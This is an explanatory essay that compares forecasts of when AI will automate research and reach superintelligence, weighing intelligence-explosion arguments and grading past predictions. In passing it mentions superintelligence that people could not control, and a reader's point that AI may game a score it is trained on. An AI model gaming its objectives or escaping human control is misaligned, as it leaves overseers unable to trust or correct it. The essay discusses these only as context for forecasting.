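In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He means systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling them. The probability he gives to the lower bar of AI that can do ordinary jobs should be at least as high.

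Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least "the better part of a decade" away. Besides METR's report, he cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, has also moved toward earlier dates, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks much of their shift toward earlier dates should have come months ago, when the companies described their pace.

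Company leaders have predicted early dates for longer. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) note that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all forecast AGI within five years. The investor Nathan Benaich went further in October 2026, ending the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) objects that nobody will be able to grade Benaich's prediction fairly because he doesn't define AGI.

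### The sceptics

Most sceptics in this debate expect AI to keep improving quickly. They doubt that automating AI research will lead to a sudden jump.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so developers may need better AI just to keep up the current pace. But Eth and Davidson estimate that returns to research are high enough for the loop to sustain itself or accelerate.

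Naam also wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration, but METR reported signs of it at Anthropic less than six weeks later. That weakens this part of his case but not necessarily the rest. If Anthropic's speed-up depended on extra chips for experiments, the loop could still be weak on fixed hardware. Naam accepts that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". Lambert (2026) argues in *Where I stand on RSI* that developers can automate only a narrow part of research, that adding AI agents brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do little about the shortages and office politics that slow the building of large models. He expects AI to help developers sustain progress while costs rise exponentially. He thinks designing and testing experiments could soon become ten times faster, but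 that people will still need time to form hypotheses and understand the results.

Lambert also suspects that the anxious culture around AI companies in San Francisco amplifies alarm, though he admits that the companies may have unpublished breakthroughs. He quotes Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but thinks progress will be so fast that people who predicted early dates will feel vindicated anyway. Anson Ho is also doubtful, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at 15%.

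Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts his median date for full automation at 2040. He discussed it with Kokotajlo in a conversation that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, so his date has moved closer too.

The latest dates come from a large panel surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80% likely. The middle half of the experts' forecast runs from 2039 to 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century moves the median to roughly the late 2050s.

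| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
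| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ngo | By September 2026 | Superintelligence | Not within 8 years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals at most non-physical tasks in every occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

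### How much comes from different milestones?

One person can give very different dates for different milestones. Patel asked the AI researchers Charlie O'Neill, Beren Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the same three milestones. The table is based on a summary that Lambert had GPT-6 Astra prepare in September, with years counted from the interview.

| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
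|---|---|---|---|
| AI worker that handles a month of ordinary office work | 1–2 years | About 3 years, most of it sooner | About 1 year for an "okay" version |
| AI researchers become ten times as productive | 5–10 years | Finds 2 years plausible | About 2 years |
| AI better than top experts at all computer-based work | 5–10 years | About 5 years in areas companies focus on | 3–4 years |

All three researchers expect AI to reach the milestone in the top row, which is close to the whole-job bar, by about 2029. So someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can still expect AI to match most office workers soon. O'Neill expects AI to do ordinary office work years before it makes researchers ten times as productive, whereas the AI Futures Project expects research to be automated first and other jobs to follow.

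Forecasters can also use the same number for different things. O'Neill thought a tenfold productivity gain for AI researchers was at least five years away. Two months later, Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers might already have one. O'Neill probably meant the parts of research that AI helps with least, since he names absorbing information and choosing the next experiment as the bottleneck, while Cotra's figure covers the work as a whole.

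But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project, whose dates are furthest apart, disagree about how fast AI will improve, not only about which milestone to forecast. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This requires less ability than the AI Futures Project's milestone, which is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Setting aside the cost condition and the time most panelists would need to agree that AGI exists, the panel's date should be earlier, but it is more than 20 years later. The panel answered before METR's report, but six months of news can't account for a gap that large.

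### How much comes from efficiency rates?

Estimates of how fast training efficiency is improving also differ, but they explain only a modest part of the gap. Suppose that compute for the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year. If efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and if efficiency grows 10-fold, it grows 50-fold. The slower rate makes the wait longer by a factor of

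ln 50 / ln 15 ≈ 1.4

A lower estimate of the current rate of progress turns a seven-year wait into a ten-year one. Erdil expects full automation in about 13 years, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. That gap is too large to come only from different estimates of the current rate, so they would have to disagree about whether the rate will change.

### One assumption worth eleven years

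Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is, meaning something like ten years of progress in six months. This would require the feedback to continue through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

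A simple calculation shows how much that one probability matters. Let q be the chance of an explosion before 2029, and suppose that an explosion leads to full automation almost immediately. Without one, assume that the chance of full automation is the same in every year from 2029. The chance that it has happened by the start of year t is then

P(t) = q + (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−h(t − 2029)))

where h is the yearly rate. With q at 20%, h has to be about 0.043, or roughly a 4% chance each year, to give Erdil's median of 2040. The table keeps h the same and changes only q.

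| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2043 |
| 20% | 2040 |
| 30% | 2037 |
| 40% | 2033 |
| 50% | 2029 |

If Erdil accepted Kokotajlo's probability and changed nothing else, his median would move at least 11 years earlier, closing most of the roughly 13-year gap between them. Most of the remaining gap comes from Kokotajlo's view that AI will probably automate AI research as early as 2027. The calculation favors early dates, because full automation includes physical work, and companies would need time to build robots even after an explosion.

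The calculation also shows why medians can exaggerate a disagreement. A difference of 30 percentage points is substantial, but reasonable people can easily differ that much about something that has never happened, and here it moves the median by more than a decade. Patel found that the two agreed far more than he had expected, and both think the chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

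Forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave the dates by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder, the first milestone in their model.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

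The three work together on the same model, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Their 10% dates differ by only five months, so they mostly disagree about how likely something is to hold AI back for a long time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found a similar pattern across all their questions. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

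### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to ordinary work?

Patel now expects an early date largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward. He thinks models will improve similarly at AI research because it also offers many results that a computer can check.

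The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI is good at proofs but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI developers don't need this, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a developer mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anybody understands it. He adds that AI is especially good at combining existing ideas with great persistence. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

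*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers further objections from readers. One reader, Cindy Wu, argued that improving a score is the easy part and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that AI can't game. Patel suggests several possible scores. Developers already measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

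The text-prediction measure, loss, makes AI research better suited to automation because nobody has to judge the result. But loss doesn't reliably predict performance on any particular task, so a system could keep lowering it without becoming much better at an accountant's job. Wu's objection is stronger for post-training, where developers have to decide what good work looks like.

Another reader, who uses AI at work every day, said the essay didn't match anything he saw there. Patel largely agrees with him about current models. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His forecast doesn't require today's skills to carry over directly, because he expects AI to become good at AI research first and then to find more general methods of learning. The Transformer, for example, came from work on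 translation but turned out to be useful for images and many other tasks.

This is a better argument than extending benchmark scores until they reach some threshold for office work. It also makes the forecast depend on three conditions all being met. AI has to become good enough at research without much human help, new methods have to keep appearing despite limited hardware, and those methods have to work for jobs where feedback is slow or vague. Patel's examples support the third condition, since new methods have often proved general. They don't help much with the second, on which Erdil and Naam disagree with him.

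### Are current methods enough?

The three researchers in Patel's interview think current methods still lack something that top experts have. O'Neill mentions memory and the amount of text a model can consider at once. Millidge is unsure about learning on the job and about the many unusual tasks in any occupation. Schulman thinks AI will need a way to settle into a workplace and learn from projects that take years. If these problems need new ideas, extending a trend in efficiency can't predict when they will be solved.

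Kokotajlo accepts that current systems learn inefficiently, but expects this to change fairly quickly once AI has automated research. He thinks current methods only need to be good enough to produce an AI researcher, which can then invent whatever is needed for other jobs. Lambert would also expect faster and less predictable change if AI began making fundamental conceptual breakthroughs, but he doesn't think running thousands of agents on measurable problems amounts to that. So this disagreement is also largely about whether AI can do research on its own.

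### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published several forecasts for the Automated Coder during 2026, as Kokotajlo and colleagues and their August update record.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Over seven months, both median forecasts moved about two years earlier. In April, the forecasters explained that coding agents had improved faster than they expected and had become far more popular with paying customers. Researchers at AI companies had also stuck to their early predictions, which the forecasters counted as weak evidence.

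Cotra's median moved the same way, from about 2050 to about 2040, in the two years after the biological anchors report. In early 2026, after another surprise, Cotra wrote the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. If the forecaster fully used the evidence available each time, nobody could predict the direction of the next revision.

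A few surprises in a row can be bad luck, especially when they share a cause, so they don't mean every forecaster should now jump to a much earlier date to get ahead of the trend. Forecasts also sometimes move later. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their medians were somewhat later. By the following February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave their medians as 2029 and the early 2030s for automated coding alone.

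### Forecasts one year ahead

The most careful test of short-range forecasts is Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scored the forecasts 421 people made in a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than the general public.

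| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a human expert | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
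| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good overall, with errors in both directions. Revenue was almost twice what the forecasters expected, partly because the starting figure was outdated. Even with a better starting figure, the growth rates most of them used would have produced forecasts that were too low. The higher revenue is some evidence against the view that AI gets better at tests without becoming more useful.

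### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts that looked further ahead were less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

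Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated how fast models would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 53% at the end of 2025. Most other forecasters predicted even lower scores on both tests.

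He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged exponential growth, in which a figure that doubles from 2% to 4% later doubles from 10% to 20% rather than rising only to 12%.

AI first solved a mathematics problem of the Millennium kind in September 2026, earlier than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

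Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. The event doesn't contradict that forecast, but its early timing was unlikely. If the yearly chance had been constant over those 15 years, it would have been only about 6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have underestimated progress on METR's tests. In spring 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. Todd had predicted about six hours and still considers that on track. The panel's 2050 date is therefore harder to trust, though forecasters can misjudge the next few months and still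 be right about the distant future.

Even forecasters who expected the fastest progress underestimated some developments. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August forecast gave the acceleration at Anthropic a probability of less than 4%. A good forecaster should be surprised to that degree about once in 25 forecasts, so the miss could be bad luck, though the group suspects its model is at fault.

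Open Philanthropy's analysis of older Metaculus predictions about AI found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. They may have underestimated gains in efficiency, which would let developers achieve better results with less compute than expected. Better training for the tests would also produce this pattern.

### Forecasts that were too fast

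Some of the most famous predictions were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September and counted one as a success, the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and three predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk had expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate doesn't represent forecasters in general.

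Three of the four failures concern work or overall ability, while the success was on a test with exact answers. This fits the evidence that AI improves faster on tasks with checkable answers than in whole jobs. According to Todd, who agreed with them, most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP and employment by now.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though not by much. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, but this happened in October. Its authors had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

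The forecasters graded their own scenario, and the result depends on how they averaged it. In February, averaging by category put progress at around 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging the individual predictions put it at 75%. Either way, the effect on the date is moderate. In the scenario, the rapid takeoff ends in December 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would end in mid-2029, and at 80% in about September 2028.

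### What a short record can show

Accurate forecasts for one year are weak evidence of who is right about 2040, partly because people with very different long-range views can make the same short-range predictions. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone like Erdil could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still give a late date, because he considered the scores weaker evidence of progress toward full automation than Lifland did.

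Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the view that AI will do whole jobs by 2030. If the progress of the past two years was twice as likely under that view as under the rival view, the odds move from 1:4 to 1:2, and the chance rises to 33%. If the progress was equally likely under both views, the chance stays at 20%. Ten correct predictions also needn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Scores in mathematics, programming and hacking all rose with the same new generation of reasoning models, so someone who guessed right about those models would have predicted the scores well in all three areas.

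The forecasts we can grade today are also an unrepresentative sample. As of 2026, a forecast that an event will happen in 2054 can have failed only if the event has already happened, so a list of failed long-range forecasts makes forecasters seem to expect events too late. A list of expired deadlines has the opposite bias, because a forecast for 2025 can have failed only if the event didn't happen by then. Predictions of a score on a fixed date are a fairer test because they can be too high or too low.

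Very few long-range forecasts of human-level AI have reached their predicted dates. In 1988 the AI scientist Hans Moravec predicted it by 2010, as *Katja Grace* recounts. He projected the growth in computing speed forward to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain, much as Cotra did later. Sixteen years after his date, AI still can't do whole jobs unaided. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this failure in 2021 to argue against Cotra's method. This is only one case, and Cotra's method also allowed for the possibility that training needs far more computing than a brain does. But it shows that a forecaster can extend a trend for two decades and still be wrong about what the trend will produce.

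The coming year may distinguish between the current views better than the last two have. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI has automated AI research by the end of 2028 without greatly speeding up progress, Erdil's doubts about an explosion will look much stronger. If AI hasn't automated research by then, the early dates will have been wrong, but forecasters still won't know whether automation would lead to an explosion.
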